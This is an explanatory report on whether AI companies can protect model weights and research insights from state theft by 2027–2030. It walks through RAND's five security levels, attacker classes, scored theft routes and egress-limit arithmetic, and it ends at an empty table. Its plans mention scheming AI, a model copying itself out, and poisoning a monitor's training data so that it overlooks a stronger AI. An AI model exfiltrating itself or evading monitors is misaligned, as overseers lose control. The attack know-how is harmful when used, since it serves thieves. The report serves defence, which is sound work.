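# How ready AI companies' security is for AGI between 2027 and 2030

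## What could be stolen, and why forecasts of AGI by 2027–2030 matter

Frontier AI security means protecting the most advanced AI models, and the knowledge behind them, from theft and tampering. The companies that develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have always had a commercial reason to protect them, and national security is now a second reason. These companies expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, perhaps within a few years. A government without AGI might try to steal it. In 2025, critics said the companies' defenses could not stop a capable state from doing so.

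### Weights and insights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The American research organization RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights would be worth more to a thief than anything else a developer owns, because a thief who copied them could skip the cost of training, the data collection and the research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023.

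To use the copy, the thief needs only two more things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text. The other is the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and the thief may be able to work that out from the weights themselves. The model then runs on the thief's own machines, where its developer cannot monitor it, restrict it or switch it off. Leading models have escaped before. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and then guarding the remaining copies has no point.)

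The second asset, algorithmic insights, is harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 work, describes them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ideas about training, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also include methods that developers apply after the main training run, and ways of making a finished model run faster or answer better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods lag by a year needs almost three times the computing power (2^(12/8)) to get the same result.

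Reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates how stealing a training technique differs from stealing a model's weights. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. The technique did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what would have happened if an adversary had obtained the core of it before researchers described it in public. The adversary would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation. A thief who copied the weights of one finished assistant would have had a working product on the first day but no knowledge of how to build its successor.

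Stolen insights, such as a training recipe, are of little direct use without chips, data and skilled engineers, though a thief can sell them to someone who has these. They are therefore most attractive to states and companies with their own AI programs, especially those short of hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite reportedly being trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credit the result at least partly to better algorithms. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's savings, since its widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

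The two assets also leak in different ways. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, so copying them out takes time and produces traffic that a defender can notice or slow down. An insight may fit into a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that an idea as valuable as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights are also held in code, documents, slides and the memories of everyone who works with them, so no company can keep every copy in one secure place.

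### Attackers, from criminals to states

Security engineers usually ask which attacker a system should withstand rather than whether it is secure in general, because protections cost money and slow down work, and a measure that defeats one attacker may do nothing against another. For instance, installing software updates promptly stops an intruder who relies on published flaws, but not one who has a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

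RAND therefore sorts attackers by operational capacity, which combines staff, time, money and prior access. It places a well-known criminal hacking group in the middle of the scale, and assumes such an operation has ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million and attack infrastructure they already own. A standard operation by a leading state involves about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million. The top level covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most. These involve 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of anything public.

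A state actor, meaning a government's intelligence or military service or a group working for one, has advantages besides money. It has legal cover at home and can intercept communications on the networks that carry them. It employs hackers, people who recruit spies, and people who break into buildings. It also draws on access that its services may have built up over decades, which the budget for a single operation leaves out. Operations costing $10 million are routine for the top cyber powers, and RAND estimates that each can mount more than 100 of them a year. One would cost about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so stealing a model could look like a bargain to a state even if the model were not a top priority.

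An insider threat is harm by someone with legitimate access, whether a willing spy, a coerced employee or a person whose account an outsider has taken over. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. An insider has far fewer resources than a syndicate but may be a senior researcher who already works with the sensitive material. The classes overlap because a state can create insiders by bribing, blackmailing or seducing employees, or by getting its own candidate hired.

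Attackers of that kind are hard to resist, even for organizations that treat secrecy as a central duty. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the 2024 RAND report's first author, said that Iran's secret nuclear program and most American national security agencies had failed to prevent breaches. This doesn't prove that weights are indefensible, because a breach somewhere in a large agency does not mean that its best-guarded secret got out. But an AI company is more exposed than a secret program, because it makes money by keeping its models available online to customers.

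### When the companies and forecasters expect such systems

Protection against states takes years to build, so whether companies will be ready depends heavily on when they will have a model worth a state's best effort to steal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The companies' written statements are more guarded, and the more recent ones concern automated AI R&D, a narrower milestone than AGI in which AI systems do most or all of the research that produces the next AI systems.

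Google DeepMind's statement is the oldest and most tentative. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about timing but find it "plausible" that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030. They plan for AGI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Anthropic gives an earlier date. The October 19, 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. A dramatic speed-up with humans still in charge would fit this wording, though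 people sometimes shorten it to a forecast of full automation in 2027.

OpenAI's target, which is not a forecast, is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI on September 6, reported "strong progress" toward it. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI says it should work under human supervision. The company also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's own data for the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

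The boldest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. When that scenario appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

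Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends, and most of the resulting dates fell in 2027, although one based on staff's own reports of how much AI helps them was mid-2028. They published in a hurry and cautioned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also warn that if a company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

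Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but rejects what the AI Futures Project concluded from it. He argues that faster AI research is evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but doesn't show that a model that excels at AI research will quickly excel at everything else, since progress in other fields may have to wait for data that only those fields can supply. He also names computing power for experiments as a likely driver of the acceleration. The first objection matters less for security than for forecasts of superintelligence. A model that could do only AI research would still be very valuable to steal, because the thief could use it as a research staff to produce new insights. His point about computing power matters more for security, because if hardware explains much of the speed-up, automated research itself may be further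 away.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey taken in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2047. Under the survey's strict definition, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AI could automate AI research long before it met that standard in law or accounting, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are about different things. Some disagreement remains, and the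 panel may have been too cautious about the near term. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks at an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026. METR credited an Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

If the early dates are right, AI companies may not have enough time to build the protections they need. RAND defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, which can be used to specify those protections and check whether companies have them. In May 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing and deploying the missing defenses might take about five years. Work begun immediately would then finish in 2029, after Anthropic's date of early 2027 and OpenAI's date of March 2028. If a state copied a model's weights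 before the work was finished, the company could not take them back. If the expert panel's median date is right instead, the same work would finish two decades early.

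## RAND's five security levels, 2024

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) bases RAND's scale on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for government national security bodies and six for the security industry. The other six were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats.

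Nevo and colleagues defined five classes of attacker, listed methods of stealing model weights, estimated which attackers could use each method, and sorted defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number.

### The attackers and their methods

RAND (2024) numbers the attacker classes, its operational capacities, from OC1 to OC5.

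| Class | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional looking for an easy target | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
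| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Because the classes describe operations, the same group can fall into more than one class. A skilled criminal gang counts as OC2 when it launches untargeted attacks and as OC3 when it concentrates on one company. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, so a company that can stop a state's routine operations may still be far from stopping the state's best ones.

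Nevo and colleagues then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes by which an attacker can get closer to the weights. They included a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The routes fall into nine categories:

- Running unauthorized code (4 vectors). The attacker exploits software flaws, from old ones that the company never patched to a large stock of zero-days.
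- Compromising credentials (4). The attacker steals or guesses passwords and keys. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, an intruder used an old flaw in a program on an employee's home computer to record the employee's password.
- Undermining access control (4). The attacker breaks the login or encryption system itself. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products.
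- Bypassing the main defenses (3). The attacker finds a misconfigured server or a forgotten copy. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data because an access token opened more than it should have.
- AI-specific attacks (5). These include exploiting flaws in machine learning software and working out the weights from a model's answers. They also include distillation, in which the attacker trains another model on those answers and so copies the abilities without the weights.
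- Unusual access to data or networks (3). The attacker taps wires, reads signals that leak from equipment, or reaches computers that have no internet connection. One expert told RAND that supposedly isolated classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.
- Physical access (7). The methods run from planted USB devices to armed break-ins and military takeover. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180.
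- Supply chain attacks (3). The attacker corrupts the products or vendors on which the company relies. Thieves reached customer data at the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.
- Human intelligence (5). Besides recruiting or planting insiders, the attacker may gain leverage over the whole company, for example as an investor. A recruiter can hide which state he works for and pose as a campaigner for slower AI progress if the employee holds that view.

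For every route and every class of attacker, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed. A score of 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. These rows come from the table by Nevo and colleagues:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
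| Finding or buying a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the full table, OC3 attackers get the top score on 2 of the 38 routes, OC4 attackers on 9 and OC5 attackers on 20, including all five kinds of human intelligence. Nine routes score 1 for every class below OC4 and higher for states. (RAND's own text gives eight, and its summary "about a dozen".)

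The experts assumed an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores do not give the chance of stealing weights from a well-defended company. The scores are least certain for state attackers, who matter most for AGI, because the experts agreed much less about them than about OC1 to OC3. Most experts also commented on only a minority of the routes.

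Nevo and colleagues used the table as a starting point for the levels. They assigned defenses against each attack to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that attack, then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defenses.

### SL1 to SL3: from amateurs to insiders

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 should stop amateurs, and a company can meet most of its requirements by using a reputable cloud provider and following ordinary good practice. The company encrypts the weights, limits employees' access to what their jobs require, asks for a second login factor and installs updates within about two weeks. The security team may be one person.

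SL2 should stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. A company at SL2 applies standard protections everywhere. It keeps weights on servers and off laptops, tracks every copy, requires physical security keys for sensitive logins and hires outsiders to try to break in. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

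SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so the company must assume that an attacker already has a valid login or knows of a flaw nobody else has found. The company stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it doesn't share with anyone, and researchers cannot make their own copies. RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 more could run their own code on the weights through a system that limits the code's output. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

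Most employees need to use the weights but never need to read the file itself. A hardened interface takes advantage of this by letting them run or adjust the model without being able to copy it. RAND describes three versions:

- The interface accepts only operations that the security team has vetted, such as sending in text and getting the model's answer back. The vetting has to be strict. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an engineer could call it again and again until he had them all.
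- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but only a small amount of data can come out.
- Researchers work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Researchers would have to change how they work, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give full access to the weights, which makes them incompatible with these designs.

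SL3 also includes background checks, a program to detect insider threats, and suppliers whose security matches the company's own. The security team has at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. It maintains two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

### From SL3 to SL4: protection in hardware

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states. A state may have dozens of zero-days, enough to defeat both the software that protects the weights and the software that detects intruders. At SL4 the company therefore does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

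It keeps the weights on physically separate systems with a few defined connections to the outside. Each connection runs through a specialized chip that can pass requests to the model but cannot run other code. Hardware also caps the total data sent out, whereas SL3 limits output on only some interfaces. Activity logs travel over a one-way link, so an intruder cannot edit them. RAND suspects that a cloud provider's standard service could not meet these requirements, although a custom arrangement might.

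SL4 also adds confidential computing, which protects weights while the model is running. A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine could copy them then. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. The sealed part generates the key, never releases it, and runs only code that the company has audited and signed. That code can output only the model's response. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 the versions for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, were not ready for production and did not protect against physical attacks.

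The company also checks its supply chain more deeply, including the source code built into its hardware. RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. Devices with access run only approved programs. Popular machine learning platforms depend on so much outside code that they would probably fail the review, so the company would have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

At SL4, the security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, and can veto product decisions. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for review, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The company now has four independent layers of defense. SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, and the experts argued most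 about the measures that slow down work.

### What an egress limit stops

An egress limit caps outgoing data, which slows the theft of a model's weights. If the weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits), a thief can copy them in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, the copy takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders more time to notice. RAND's far stricter example for SL4 would limit total output to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, or about 13 kilobits a second in this case, so a full copy would take 20 years.

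A thief may not need all the data, however. Models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If the company stores 16 bits per weight, rounding shrinks the terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which would take 23 days to steal at 1 megabit a second. Many large models also consist of specialized parts that work on different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. Stealing a quarter of the rounded copy would take less than six days. RAND therefore advises companies to set the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

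The limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or stealing a less secure copy elsewhere. It also does not protect small secrets such as an encryption key or a page describing a training method, which would get through in seconds even at 13 kilobits a second. Nor does it prevent distillation, which uses answers that the company sends out on purpose. If small models become dangerous, the method may stop working altogether, because a 10-gigabyte model would take only 22 hours to send out at 1 megabit a second.

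Some of the experts thought egress limits were extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to normal work. A system limited to 13 kilobits a second can send about 1,600 characters of text per second, which is far too few for a popular chatbot. A company running one would have to spread its customers over many separate systems or accept a looser limit.

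### From SL4 to SL5: isolation

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

Training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, moves to a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month. These limits prevent even people with approved access from taking out large amounts of data.

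A completely isolated network cannot serve customers, so for serving them RAND proposed a device modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a digital key on request but never reveals it. Organizations that vouch for the identity of websites can protect their extremely sensitive keys in such modules. RAND's version would hold a whole model and could run and fine-tune it, but would have no way of outputting the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals but knew of no existing implementation. Engineers would still have to work out how thousands of these devices could exchange data efficiently, how to copy weights from one to another, and how to keep an attacker from reconstructing the weights from fine-tuning results.

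At SL5 the company also writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. It buys hardware only from suppliers that such a source recommends, proves mathematically that critical hardware components work as designed, and inspects devices about once a week for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and executives get bodyguards and counterintelligence support.

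At SL5, security takes priority even when the product is down. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair a critical failure, because a capable attacker might have caused the failure to get them to connect one. The company also maintains eight independent layers of defense, up from four at SL4.

### What RAND said about reaching SL5

RAND says that SL5 is "currently not possible" to achieve and that realizing all of its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community." Without naming SL5, RAND's summary says that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible", and that developing, implementing and deploying the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)".

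RAND judged SL5 out of reach as of mid-2024, but did not call it impossible in principle. It gave five years as an example, not a forecast, counted from when the work begins. RAND thought it unclear whether companies would start without outside prompting. It expected them to need help from national security agencies, but did not say that a government must run the project.

RAND's statements about how much remains to be invented are in some tension. RAND says it "avoided solutions that require novel research or for which feasibility is unknown", but it also says companies need more research and development before they can offer a model to customers at SL5. The main example of what still needs development is a device that would hold a whole model, and a five-year schedule depends on someone building it.

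RAND was more optimistic about the basics. It listed eight urgent measures, including central storage, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces and insider threat programs, and thought a company could complete most of them within about a year if it made them a priority. In 2024 the leading companies had not fully implemented them. RAND generally recommended finishing one level before investing in the next, but said a company that had to climb several levels within a few years might need to start on the slowest parts of the higher levels right away.

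### Limits of the scale

RAND calls its lists of measures preliminary and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some of the numbers are only rough examples. At SL5, 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. For a one-terabyte model, that amounts to 60 percent of the weights in a year, twelve times the SL4 example, though at SL5 people have to approve each transfer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in 2026, develops the top level into a standard for AI data centers.

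The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that completed the whole SL5 list would therefore still not be sure it was safe from a determined state. The estimates may also understate the threat, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

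A company that has met nine-tenths of a level's requirements may be no safer from the attackers that level is meant to stop than one that has met half, because a single gap can be enough for them to steal the weights. For example, if a company meets every other SL4 requirement but leaves an old copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief can take that copy. More spending on software security would not make up for the poorly guarded server, or for an employee who accepts a bribe.

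The scale covers only the theft of weights, not tampering with a model, misuse through normal customer access, or the theft of code or research methods. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a separate five-level scale for algorithmic insights. RAND did not say which models need which level. It wrote that the choice depends on what a model can do, whether its abilities could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere.

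## The complaint of 2025 and the levels that independent plans called for

RAND set out what each security level requires but left others to decide which AI systems need which level. Between December 2024 and April 2025, several writers who thought AGI might arrive soon proposed answers. Most of them wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, and most thought AI companies were not preparing for the systems they expected to build.

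### Hobbhahn's complaint

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in early January 2025, he imagined an AI company asking him for advice. The company fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn wanted to have the best possible answer ready, and did not think anyone had published a good one.

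In his scenario, AI systems in 2026 reliably complete machine learning tasks that take a person eight hours, and sometimes produce research good enough for a leading conference. In 2027, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss of ability. A year later, companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers, and by 2030 billions of AI systems with superhuman abilities work throughout society, including in politics and the military. These were his median dates. He asked only that people who expected slower progress give the scenario more than a 10 percent chance, which he thought was enough to require a plan.

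Hobbhahn thought the existing lists of ideas were inadequate given the stakes, though he noted that they were not meant to be complete. He considered companies' responsible scaling policies, which describe the safeguards a company will add as its models become more capable, a good start but not detailed enough. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, which tracks companies' safety practices, later made a similar complaint about the security promises in such policies. Hobbhahn wanted companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out any secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could improve them. His complaint was about public plans, so the companies may have had internal ones.

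He named two minimum conditions for avoiding a catastrophe. The first AI to speed up safety research greatly must not get away with scheming, meaning secretly working against its developer. The company must also protect its weights and intellectual property at "SL4 or higher" by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, which happens in 2027 in his scenario. He gave security this priority because other safety work depends on it. A thief who copies a model need not use any of the developer's safety measures. Poor security might also let the model copy itself out of the company, or let an intruder retrain it on the company's machines.

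Hobbhahn asked for the same security level for algorithmic insights as for weights. RAND's lists contain no measures for insights, and he expected them to need somewhat different measures from weights. His "SL4" for insights therefore identifies the attackers a company should keep out, but doesn't specify the measures for doing so.

Hobbhahn thought it was probably impossible to implement everything on RAND's SL5 list within two or three years, so companies would have to decide what to do first. Some of the measures that matter most when AI research becomes automated might take years to develop, so companies would need to start on them long before they seemed necessary. He also wanted companies to give their security teams each new model about three months before its release, so the teams could use it to find weaknesses in the company's own systems. He said he was not a security expert and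 asked someone who was to write a proper strategy.

### What his readers added

Hobbhahn did not say which level the companies had reached, but two of his readers disagreed about Google's security. One, who had worked there for about four years from 2014, thought it was better than the US government's. He said Google required several people to approve sensitive actions, so a foreign state would gain nothing by threatening one employee's family. The other replied that Google's safety framework described its next step up as approximately RAND's level 3, which implied that the company was still below it. The former employee thought this put too much weight on a few words in a policy document. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* rated the industry slightly higher, with most AI companies at SL2 or SL3.

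Asher Brass objected that SL4 was too low, because we should expect a top-priority operation by a leading state to succeed against companies that reach only that level. This follows from RAND's definitions, and it causes a problem for Hobbhahn's plan, in which one or a few American projects stay ahead and use their first AGI for safety research. If China has the same model, the American projects may no longer have a lead that gives them time for that research. Brass agreed that companies almost certainly could not reach SL5 alone in two or three years. He concluded that a plan must either get them to SL5 some other way or still work after a theft. He suggested heavy government investment and assistance, or an international project that includes the states most able to steal the model. He was skeptical that the companies would use their own AI for defense quickly enough to close the gap.

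A reader called Akash argued that the whole plan assumed governments would not react in time. He sketched an alternative aimed mainly at getting the US government involved, partly so that it could greatly improve security. People would demonstrate dangerous AI abilities to officials, practice explaining the risks to senior policymakers, and prepare designs for a government-led project in case politicians suddenly wanted one. He thought nobody could be confident that the government would stay out, since it had changed course quickly before, for example after the September 11 attacks. Hobbhahn also expected the government and the military to protect the leading project, but he said little about how that would happen.

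Another reader thought the post was too gloomy, and that things could still turn out well without SL4, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn agreed, and said it would be more accurate to say that going without such measures means taking more risk than humanity should. His choice of SL4 is therefore a judgment about acceptable risk, and someone who accepts more risk could reasonably choose a lower level.

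### Two more plans from January 2025

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), by one of Hobbhahn's colleagues at Apollo Research, argued that a technology with catastrophic risks needs SL5 and that the leading companies were at least several years away from even a minimal version of it. One reason is that AI researchers use many programs written by independent developers, and SL5's limits on outside software would rule out many of them. A company could write its own replacements, but these would have fewer users to find their flaws, and hiring more engineers to write them would add people who could plant a flaw on purpose.

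The same author expected strict security to slow research a lot, and safety research perhaps most of all. Much safety research consists of testing the newest model in many ways to see how it reacts, and giving many people such access makes theft easier. Researchers would also have to wait for permission to run experiments and would see fewer of their colleagues' results. The author considered this a small sacrifice for a company that builds something so dangerous.

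SL5 would not prevent every catastrophe either, because an attacker could sabotage a model without stealing it. A company can restrict what leaves its isolated network, but it has to bring in large amounts of training data. If the company uses a trusted AI to monitor a more powerful one that may be scheming, an attacker could plant harmful examples in the monitor's training data to teach it to overlook certain behavior. The more powerful AI could then do the rest of the damage itself.

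The author still saw value in security below SL5. The most capable states, like the developer, don't want terrorists to have AGI, so they would probably guard a stolen copy. A company that stops everyone except those states at least keeps the number of owners small. But the author thought that other groups would probably build AGI within a year of the first, and that only strong intervention by the US government could then stop it from spreading.

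Josh Clymer posted *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* on January 29, 2025. He wrote it for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, and assumed Magma would have AI better than top human experts in less than three years. Clymer made "extreme security" one of three priorities for early preparation, along with warning the world about the risks and getting ready to use AI for safety research. He said protecting the weights might eventually mean resisting the best-funded attacks by the most capable states, which is RAND's description of OC5, though he did not pick a RAND level himself.

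Clymer concentrated on weights because he thought they were easier to protect than algorithmic insights and arguably more important. He wanted Magma to improve its security steadily while starting research on the measures with the longest lead times. If it worked only toward the highest level and ran out of time, it might not even stop criminals. Government agencies would have to be involved early because they have long experience breaking into companies and know attack methods that nobody else does. Like Hobbhahn, Clymer said he was not a security expert.

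His advice on speed makes the security work more difficult. He recommends that Magma develop AI about as fast as it can until AI makes its software research more than three times faster. Until then, safety preparation should slow Magma down by no more than about 5 percent. If strict security slows research as much as the Apollo author expected, Magma can design and test its strongest protections during this period but cannot use them day to day. It would have to introduce them just as its research accelerates.

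### SL5 once AI speeds up research tenfold

A few weeks earlier, in late 2024, *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* proposed a plan for when AI makes AI research ten times faster. It recommended starting with defense, for instance by having AI write secure software and search for flaws before attackers find them. A commenter thought this still put too little emphasis on security. The commenter wanted SL5 for the weights by the time of the tenfold speed-up and, soon afterward, the same protection for algorithmic insights and against unauthorized use of a company's models, such as a foreign state secretly designing weapons on the company's own computers. The commenter did not think companies were on track and expected "a huge scramble".

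"Ten times faster" can mean either that AI progress itself is ten times faster or only that the company has the equivalent of ten times as much research labor. In the second case, progress might speed up much less, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The commenter admitted that protection against states might not be the most important thing in that case, but wanted SL5 in both.

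When another user, jbash, replied that no defense was fully state-proof, the commenter defined the standard as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years. "Top-priority" means one of China's three most important cyberattacks of the year, which the commenter equated with RAND's OC5. A company that met this standard would still have a 10 to 20 percent chance of losing its weights to a single effort. If two states made independent efforts, each with a 15 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 28 percent.

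Jbash, who had worked in formal security, did not believe that anyone could give a file in daily use that much protection for two years. He argued that RAND's measures left out many standard spying techniques, and that companies would refuse the most important measures anyway, particularly complete isolation and strict control of suppliers. In his experience, organizations that hear what a high level of security requires often say no, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. He thought companies that accepted the measures would more or less have to shut down, and whoever refused them would take the lead. He preferred to prepare for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defenses would probably fail.

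Jbash gave no evidence beyond his experience, and some of the experts RAND interviewed were more optimistic. But his argument about incentives doesn't depend on whether SL5 is technically possible. A company that isolates its systems will fall behind competitors that don't, unless a government imposes the same rules on everyone.

### The forecast in *AI 2027*

The other texts contain recommendations for companies, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to predict what would happen. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) split RAND's scale into two.

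One scale is for weights. To reach a level on it, a company must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. The other is for algorithmic insights, and there the company must have a 95 percent chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes of knowledge from the past month. Dean forecast these levels for OpenBrain:

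| Date | Weights | Insights | Speed of AI research compared with no AI help | Staff with access to key insights | Of these, leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
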